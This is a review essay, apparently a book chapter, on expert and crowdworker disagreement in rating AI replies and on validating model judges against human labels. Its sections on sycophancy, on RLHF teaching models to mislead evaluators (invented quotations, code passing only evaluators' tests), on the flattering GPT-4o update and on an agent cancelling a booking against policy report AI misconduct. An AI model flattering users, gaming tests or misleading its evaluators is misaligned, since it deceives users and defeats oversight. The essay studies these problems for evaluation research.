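Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree on principle and that better calibration would not change this. Their main example is the boundaries factor, but the wording of the guidelines could explain much of the disagreement more simply. Level 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and adds that the reply oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when the user needs it. A reply that recommends a psychiatrist but never discloses that it comes from an AI fits neither level. C may have applied "No disclaimer" literally,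 while A gave credit for the recommendation.

The guidelines could have split this into two questions, whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care where needed. A and C would probably have given the same answers as each other for most replies. They might still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must always identify itself. That disagreement produced hundreds of conflicting scores under the original guidelines, but it concerns a single policy question, which a developer can debate openly and settle once.

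The scoring of harm shows how easily a scale causes confusion. On the printed scale, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, yet Jafari and colleagues interpret high scores from C, the psychiatrist, on the two harm factors as a sign that C found the replies more harmful than the others did. If C used the scale as printed, C found the replies less dangerous than the other two raters did and was not uniformly strict.

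The paper also cites a negative Krippendorff's alpha (−0.203) for boundaries as evidence that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. Alpha also falls when some raters are stricter than others, so it would be negative if rater A always gave a 4 and rater C always gave a 2. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together.

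The study's main limit is its panel of only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each outlook had one representative, so the data can't separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from one person's habits. On boundaries, A and B differed by only 0.28 points on average, and C accounts for most of the remaining disagreement. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individuals rating inconsistently, though that could hardly explain C's 332 identical scores. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. It proves that qualified people can follow the same training and still produce labels that are poor as a single standard, but it doesn't show how common this is.

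They argue that discussion wouldn't help, partly because the psychiatrists had already had a calibration session and a longer one might only have made them conform. But discussion can do more than make people conform. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical evidence, and they agreed more after the researchers clarified the instructions and had them talk through their disagreements. Agreement was also higher on 15 documents that they rated independently and hadn't discussed, so they had learned a shared way of reading the questions and weren't just giving in on particular items. This doesn't prove that the shared reading was better.

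Adjudication also wouldn't force anybody to abandon a clinical philosophy, because a psychiatrist can apply a standard without endorsing it, as annotators do under prescriptive guidelines. The remaining reason against adjudication is that no correct answer exists. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." That is true if we judge only the text. But A, B and C all made claims about consequences, such as whether a cold reply drives people away. A trial that followed users could test some of those claims, while rating the same replies again could not.

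*VERA-MH*, a safety test for chatbots, provides evidence that clinicians can agree about suicide risk (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026). Its rubric has up to 35 questions, most of them answered yes or no. The questions cover the most serious failures first, and each answer determines the next question. Practicing clinicians independently rated simulated conversations, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Belli and colleagues report that the step-by-step format made the clinicians more consistent.

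The two studies used different conversations and asked for different judgements, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.09 doesn't measure the effect of a better format. Most of the VERA-MH team works for Spring Health, a mental health company. Still, the results suggest that clinicians with different outlooks can agree on suicide risk. VERA-MH's developers had already settled the differences of principle when they chose the rubric's questions and decided which failures were the most serious.

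### Disagreement in larger groups

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, makes it possible to measure disagreement among many more physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether a reply met one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Part of their agreement could be due to chance, because they marked 77% of criteria as met, and people who did so at random would disagree only about 35% of the time.

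The physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variance in judgements, which suggests that physicians differed little in general strictness. The criterion being judged, one of 34, explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% was specific to the case. That remainder could include the effect of an outlook like C's, if the outlook affects only certain replies. It could also include carelessness because, as in the psychiatry study, nobody judged the same case twice.

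A separate group of physicians had labeled the type of uncertainty in many of the prompts. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer, and 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Doctors can apparently agree on whether a reply handles an open medical question well, but they agree less often when each has to guess the missing details. Developers can reduce that kind of disagreement by supplying the missing facts. The effect is clear but limited, since these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

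Agreement also depends on which quality the experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, although the true value for endorsing could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Averaging the three would hide which labels a developer can rely on.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual experts' scores. Nine specialists in language technology and IT had scored business proposals, and the researchers adjusted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce each person's scores. Giving the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their professional background lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit,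 or that the experts, who wrote down their criteria after scoring, were partly rationalizing. The same caution applies to the psychiatrists' interviews.

The experts were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though the others moved by just one point. The sample could have been as small as eight scores, since 37.5% is three out of eight.

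Lin and colleagues conclude that qualities needing outside knowledge or value judgements are the hardest to model. Their model matched experts' scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. However, random guessing would beat 4% on any scale with 24 points or fewer. A model that does worse than chance must be systematically giving scores that the experts avoid, which could be a fault of the model more than a property of expert judgement.

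Experts can't be expected to remove disagreements that don't come from ignorance, and most disagreements in ordinary preference data apparently don't. Preferences diverged on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, according to Zhang and colleagues, whose ten overlapping causes fall into four classes:

| Class | Causes, with shares in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | What might reduce it |
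|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Several valid readings (20%, 22%) | More context |
| Response style | Length (38%, 44%), format (20%, 32%), taste (14%, 22%), complexity (10%, 10%) | A description of the reader, or a house style |
| Refusals | Safety (16%, 0%), the model's abilities (4%, 4%), whether to refuse (5%, 4%), how to refuse (20%, 0%) | A written policy |
| Errors | Mistakes in a reply (14%, 24%) | Better-qualified annotators |

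The remedies in the last column are not from the study, but they follow from the causes. Expertise helps most with errors. It does little to resolve disagreements about length or about what the user meant. The psychiatrists' argument over disclaimers most resembles the disagreements about how to refuse, where both replies decline the request but annotators disagree about the right way to do it.

### What to do with ratings of 1, 1 and 5

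Suppose that three psychiatrists rate the safety of a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts. Two give it a 1, for dangerous, and one gives it a 5, for safe. The developer has several ways to turn these ratings into a label:

| Method | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | A score that two psychiatrists gave | The dissent, since 1, 1, 1 gets the same label |
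| Average | 2.33 | Some influence for every rating | The split, since 2, 2, 3 gets the same label |
| Adjudicated label | 1, 5 or a score in between | The reasons, if someone records them | The independence of the ratings |
| Full distribution | Two-thirds 1, one-third 5 | How divided the psychiatrists were | The reasons, and a ready decision |
| Separate standards | 1 under one standard, 5 under another | Two consistent views | A common answer, and most of the data behind each view |

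The right choice depends on why the third psychiatrist gave a 5, which can't be determined from the three ratings alone. The psychiatrist may have overlooked a sentence naming a lethal dose, in which case the 5 is an error that both the average and the distribution preserve. Or the psychiatrist may have thought that 5 meant the most harm. Or all three may have noticed the same things, but the two who gave a 1 consider any reply without a disclaimer dangerous, while the third thinks a referral to a crisis line is enough.

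Adjudication is the only one of these methods that investigates why experts disagree. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters whose scores differ by two or more points discuss them by exchanging written justifications, then agree on either original score or a third one and record why. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior hematologist settled disagreements about patients' records and separated slips that wouldn't alter a clinical decision from conclusions that would lead to different treatment. A record of the disagreement is more useful than the final label, because the developer can use it to decide whether to retrain an annotator or rewrite the guidelines. However, the most senior or most stubborn person can prevail, and the label then looks like a consensus.

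A distribution avoids that danger, but three ratings are too few to estimate one. If one of three psychiatrists rates a reply safe, the share of all psychiatrists who would agree could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Since large panels are expensive, some researchers train models to predict how much ratings would vary. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each reply an average score and a variance. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred reply as often as a standard reward model did (66%), but it was weak at detecting disagreement. Given one comparison that strongly divided annotators and one that didn't, it identified the divisive one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing.

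Separate standards make the most sense when the setting is known. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before rating anything, so that a crisis line could give more weight to those whose approach fits its work. They acknowledge that this fails for a general chatbot, because its next user could be curious or in crisis. Grouping annotators by demographics is riskier still. Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 papers, that group membership doesn't reliably predict how a person will label an item, and that a model with little data about a group may fall back on stereotypes.

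### Keeping the variation or choosing one answer

Barbara Plank, a researcher in language technology, introduced the term *human label variation* in 2022 for legitimate disagreement among annotators, as distinct from error. *Perspectivism* is the broader approach of building datasets and models around several viewpoints instead of reducing them to one gold label. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it expresses the plurality of human values. They want developers to choose annotators who reflect the population a system will serve and to publish every annotator's labels.

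The case for publishing individual labels is strong even for someone who rejects the other arguments against a single label. Anyone can calculate a majority or an average from individual labels, but publishing only the result loses the labels themselves. Individual labels also let others check whether a vote discarded from the gold label was careless or considered.

The claim that variation is valuable in itself is harder to accept, because labels contain mistakes as well as values, and the two look alike. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks, and they concede that disagreement in existing datasets may partly reflect confusion and fatigue. If one psychiatrist gives a 5 because they overlooked a lethal dose, that 5 doesn't represent anyone's perspective. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept the distinction between variation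 and error but describe telling them apart as a practical challenge. Until developers can do so, preserving variation will also preserve many errors.

The argument for a single answer is that somebody has to act. A chatbot can send a suicidal user only one reply, and a reply that averages two clinical philosophies might be worse than one that follows either. Written rules also make a company accountable, because critics can read them and object. Xu, Santosh and Plank grant that some settings need one decision and point to courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissents alongside it.

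A developer who needs one decision still has a reason to keep all the ratings. Suppose sending a dangerous reply is ten times as bad as withholding a safe one. The developer should then withhold any reply with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. If the ratings are 1, 5 and 5, a majority label marks the reply as safe, and the developer never learns that one of the three psychiatrists considered it dangerous. Majority voting treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true of safety decisions.

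A single standard can hide disagreement among experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The company still wrote detailed guides to desired behavior, consulted outside experts on them, and used them to train and test its models. In its automated tests, a new version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behavior in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. A single standard is reasonable for a product that has to answer everyone, but the 91% measures compliance with OpenAI's guides, and a clinician who disagrees with them could consider some of the compliant replies undesirable. Publishing the experts' individual verdicts alongside the score would show how many such replies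 there are.

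## When people prefer a wrong answer

No answer key could settle the psychiatrists' disagreement about disclaimers, but many other questions do have a key, and people can prefer an answer that contradicts it. Suppose one reply to the biology question about the cancer allele gives only the stored answer, "D. 38/400". Another explains that the two alleles have frequencies of 1/20 and 19/20, multiplies them, and confidently concludes that 19/400 of the population are carriers. The second reply leaves out a factor of two, because a carrier can inherit the allele from either parent. An annotator who misses the error may well prefer this reply for its explanation, even though it scores zero against the key.

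People usually prefer the more correct answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. A language model assigned those scores, so some of the 16 conflicts may be due to scoring errors. Even a few conflicts matter if they consistently favor one writing style, because a model trained on the labels will use that style more.

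### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what a single quality rating measures. They showed 900 texts, such as news summaries and how-to guides, to two groups of crowdworkers. One group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, and the other rated overall quality from 1 to 5 using any criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may not have cared about factual errors, or may not have noticed them. Chance-corrected agreement on which texts contained an error was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check.

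To find out whether tone hides errors, the researchers had models write 1,500 more texts. Some models received a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others to sound cautious and uncertain. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a tone instruction, although the researchers found fewer. The comparison relies on the researchers' own labels, which is its weak point because they had designed the experiment and knew what they were looking for. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were also correlated (0.68), but perhaps partly because good texts come across as more assertive.

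The models in that experiment date from 2023. Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond tone. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The paper proposes scoring accuracy separately from other qualities. This made model judges noticeably better at assessing accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' assessments, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to judge accuracy even when asked about it separately.

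### Agreement with the user

A model is *sycophantic* if it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with their mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of this behavior in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. No feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

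The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They chose the persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts, so it was much more convincing than ordinary flattery. The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human preferences, scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

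Crowdworkers who compared the explained correction with the agreeing reply also mostly chose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, so their errors more likely arose because they didn't know the answer and one reply was well argued. They are unlikely to have erred because they wanted their own views confirmed, since they were judging replies to somebody else's mistake.

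Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model classify the user's claims as well as how far each reply agreed with them. They calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Community Alignment is a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four replies:

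| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits HH-RLHF, where the margin falls to 3.4% for invalid moral claims, but not Arena, where the same kind of claim has the largest margin in the table. Arena's voters write their own prompts, so many were probably judging replies to their own opinions. In Community Alignment, 70% of comparisons were ties on agreeableness, which helps keep its margins small. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about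 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Experiments with users suggest that people like support more than obvious flattery. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality than another model's and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of validation and found that perceived quality rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for openly sycophantic ones. But an impartial manner can also lower approval. Users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective assistant lower on respect than an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic ones.

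### Training on approval

If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, a model trained on their approval might learn to produce them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the story task, they trained one reward model on Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

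People then judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The share of all outputs they approved went up, and so did the share of wrong outputs they approved:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
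| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's correctness barely changed, but its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. One of the trained model's programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

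The story results have a serious flaw, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program cut off each story so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models never received the story. Training could therefore make the arguments more persuasive but had almost no way to make the answers more correct.

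Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with complete stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors are also more convincing. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

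The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF leaves correctness unchanged. It is still decent evidence that training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch when the model can't find the right answer and the people judging it can't check. Developers may face that situation whenever they collect preferences on problems too hard for both the model and the annotators.

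### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

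The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

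How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the ratings. The trial's failure is easier to explain, because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users like being flattered, both the training and the trial will favor a flattering model. The testers' doubts were the only evidence from a different source.

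In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that users later regret, but it won't help if a user never finds out that the advice was wrong.

### The dispute over Arena

Arena ranks models entirely by what visitors prefer, so companies have a reason to build models that visitors like. In the same month as the GPT-4o update, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place. Digital Watch reported in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* that users of the public version noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the model on Arena. In a statement reprinted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized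 model to optimize for human preference".

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Arena of letting a few companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. Its researchers, several from Cohere, which competes on Arena, counted 27 private versions from Meta. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

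Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from random variation between scores. A margin of about 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The paper's simulations gave gains of 50 to 100 points, but these depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

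Companies usually test model versions that really differ, and Arena approves if testing helps them find the best one. Willison objects that the policy encourages companies to game the ranking. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not any advantage a model gets from a manner that voters enjoy.

Arena has tried to measure that advantage. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes:

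P(voter prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a* − *gz*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, and *z* is the difference in length between their replies divided by the combined length. The number *g* is the effect of length on voters, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A writes 600 tokens, model B writes 200, and A wins 60% of the votes. Then *z* is 400/800, or 0.5. If *g* is 1, length adds 0.5 to A's advantage. A 60% win rate corresponds to a total advantage of only 0.41, so A's own score must be 0.09 below B's. With replies of equal length, A would win about 48% of the votes.

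The actual adjustment also covers headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later added emojis and tone to the adjustment. Replies with a very positive tone had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. The experimental Llama 4 dropped in the ranking after this expanded adjustment.

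The adjusted ranking still doesn't measure correctness. Li and colleagues point out that length can reflect real quality, for example when a reply explains each step of its reasoning. If better models tend to write longer replies for good reasons, the formula can treat some of their quality as an effect of length and subtract it from their scores.

### What an answer key leaves out

An answer key can also be a poor guide to which of two correct answers is better. A reply that derives 38/400 step by step and a reply that just gives the letter D get the same score, though only the first would help a student with the next problem. A key would also score bare and explained corrections of the 266 misconceptions equally, but a bare correction gives a user little reason to change their mind. The reward model's low scores for bare corrections were therefore justified, although it should not have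 scored falsehoods higher.

Lambert defends style more broadly in the Manning edition of the RLHF textbook. He argues that people value style for its own sake, that it is hard to separate from the information it conveys, and that RLHF would still be worth something to users if it only made models more fun. This is persuasive for the goldfish poems, but in medical advice an enjoyable reply can make an error more dangerous.

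One experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how hard it can be to choose between the two standards. The researchers trained a model with increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests from Arena's users, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena replied that a model, not its voters, had judged these answers. The trained model may instead have become better at answering what people ask, which MMLU's multiple-choice questions about subjects like biology and law can't show.

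### Which standard should govern

When a preference conflicts with the key, it is useful to test whether the annotator would withdraw the preference on learning the facts. An evaluator can point out the missing factor of two in the biology reply and ask again, without changing either reply. If the annotator now picks the other reply, the first choice was based on a factual mistake, and the key should take precedence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would presumably have withdrawn most of their mistaken approvals, since they were trying to find the correct answer and earned more when they did.

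An annotator might instead say that 19/400 is wrong but the explanation is still easier to learn from. The evaluator should then use the key to judge which reply is correct and treat the preference as evidence about clarity, which the key doesn't measure. The evaluator can record both, or compare clarity only among correct replies. The test also separates Arena voters who chose a long reply because it looked thorough, and would change their vote on learning that half of it was padding, from those who wanted every step and would keep their vote. The style adjustment treats both groups alike.

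The annotator has to learn the specific fact, because a general warning may do little, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found. The paper measured influence partly by how right people felt about a conflict with someone else and whether they intended to repair the relationship. People can therefore learn to see a chatbot as less objective and still act on what it told them.

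Sometimes the annotator's objection shows that the answer key is wrong. Anyone who rejected the key's impossible answer to the question about the four stars could explain the error, and whoever wrote the key should then withdraw that answer. The test should therefore apply to both sides, and the evaluator should ask the key's writer to respond to the annotator's argument.

A preference can also be the wrong standard even when the person keeps it after learning the facts. The user who feels better drunk might learn that drinking for relief can be a sign of dependence and still prefer the reply that encourages it. That stable, informed preference would be good evidence of what the user enjoys reading, but a developer who wants to know whether the reply is safe would still have to ask a doctor.

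## Model judges and the human labels behind them

Doctors and crowdworkers can't check every reply that a developer wants to score, so developers often use a model judge for large comparisons. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers came to rely on judges' verdicts to rank models, train reward models and filter training data. Developers usually decide whether a judge is good enough by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so an error in those labels can affect all of these uses.

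### Prompting a judge

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's request, one or two replies, a criterion and a format for the verdict. The developer can ask for a score (from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10), a yes or no, or the better of two replies, and can add a rubric or reference answer.

Scoring single replies is the least stable of these formats. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 models score the same replies ten times each, with the usual randomness in their output. For a given reply, even the most consistent models gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

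The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Llama 3 70B scored pairs of replies for which GPT-4's preference was known. On the 5-point scale, it gave the preferred reply a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in 42.5%. On the 10-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, but the share of pairs scored in the wrong order rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4, whose scores on a 10-point scale reliably separated only three levels of quality.

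Girrbach and colleagues had more success with the probabilities that a judge assigns to each possible score. If the judge assigns 70% to a score of 4 and 30% to a score of 5, the reply scores 4.3. This method makes scores repeatable and breaks most ties, and it raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. However, some of the reference labels came from GPT-4, so part of that gain is closer agreement with another model.

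### Validation against human labels

To validate a judge, evaluators typically collect several human ratings for each item, combine them into a gold label and count how often the judge matches it. In an influential 2023 study of this kind, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

High agreement with human labels is good evidence that a model judge can stand in for the annotators who produced them. Whether it is also evidence of accuracy depends on how accurate the labels are. Suppose 20% of them are wrong because annotators favored long replies. A perfectly accurate judge would match only 80% of the labels, while a judge with the same bias as the annotators could match all of them. An evaluator who picked the judge with the highest agreement would then choose the biased one and spread the annotators'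 mistake to thousands of unlabeled replies.

Sometimes the labels used to evaluate a judge come partly from another model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well a judge matches that model.

### One answer or every reasonable answer

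Using gold labels also assumes that each item has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when several ratings are reasonable. For example, an annotator may have to mark a rude joke about a politician as "toxic" or "not toxic". Under *forced choice*, the annotator picks one answer, while in a *response set* they mark every answer they consider reasonable, possibly both.

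Forced choice can hide both agreement and disagreement between an annotator and a judge. If both would mark "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable, but the annotator picks "not toxic" and the judge picks "toxic", the evaluator records a disagreement. If the annotator would mark only "not toxic" as reasonable and the judge would mark both, they may still pick the same answer.

The effect on a decision can be large. Let *y* be the share of people who pick "toxic" when forced, and let β be the probability that someone who picks "not toxic" would also accept "toxic". Then:

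share who accept "toxic" = *y* + β(1 − *y*)

If 40% of raters pick "toxic" for a joke when they must choose one label, and 30% of the rest would also accept that label (β = 0.3), then 58% accept it in total. A company that removes content when at least half of raters accept "toxic" as a reasonable label would keep the joke if it used the forced choices, but remove it if it used response sets, in which raters select every label they find reasonable.

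Guerdan and colleagues had commercial models answer in both formats. The models' β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 on whether a summary was fluent. These differences are too large for all the models to be resolving ambiguity the way people do.

The researchers then picked the best judge in the usual way, by its agreement with people's forced choices. They tested how well it decided which outputs to remove and estimated how many outputs had some property, such as toxicity. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges picked this way did as much as 31% worse than those picked by comparing response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reports 34% for one toxicity task with five judges. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, but Mistral Small came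 closer to their decisions about what to remove if people's β was 0.3 or more.

The human datasets contained only forced choices, so these figures depend on assumed values of β for the human annotators. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range based on the values they had measured for the judges, and the usual method generally did worse as β rose. The 31% is therefore a loss that could occur under plausible conditions, and typical losses may be much smaller. One failure would occur even if people's forced choices captured everything they considered reasonable. Relying on one measure of agreement would have meant choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge fluency, which would have put the estimated share of fluent summaries off by an additional 28 percentage points.

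The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell annotators when to use it. For existing datasets, evaluators can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiments, collecting both for 100 items was almost as useful for choosing a judge as collecting response sets for every item.

### Human labels for a customer-service agent

Even with clear options, people can struggle to produce a reference standard for a judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their records. A written policy forbids some changes. In one episode, the agent violates the policy by cancelling a reservation. A judge that read the polite conversation passed the episode, but the benchmark's own grader failed it because the final database didn't match the answer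 key.

Across 2,160 episodes, a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's grader only 56.2% of the time. To find out whether the judge or the grader was closer to human judgement, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 episodes without seeing the key or any automated verdict. For each episode, they assessed whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone.

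They agreed on 84.2% of episodes for the first question and 75.0% for the third, but only 65.0% for policy compliance. As planned in advance, they held one meeting to align their criteria. They decided that an episode complied if its final state did, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Then they independently labeled policy compliance again.

Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306. Both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. The number of disagreements fell from 42 to 31, so the meeting probably helped, but the annotators still disagreed on about a quarter of the episodes just after settling the criterion together.

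Across all three questions, the annotators disagreed at least once on 62 episodes, producing 80 conflicting labels. They resolved these in a second meeting, with a written reason for each. According to Im, policy compliance caused trouble because it combines several tasks: interpreting the policy, working out what the agent should have done, and assessing the outcome.

The table compares the final labels with several evaluators. The "change check" is a simple program that checks whether the task called for a change to the data and whether the agent made one. The first three columns show agreement with the human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes:

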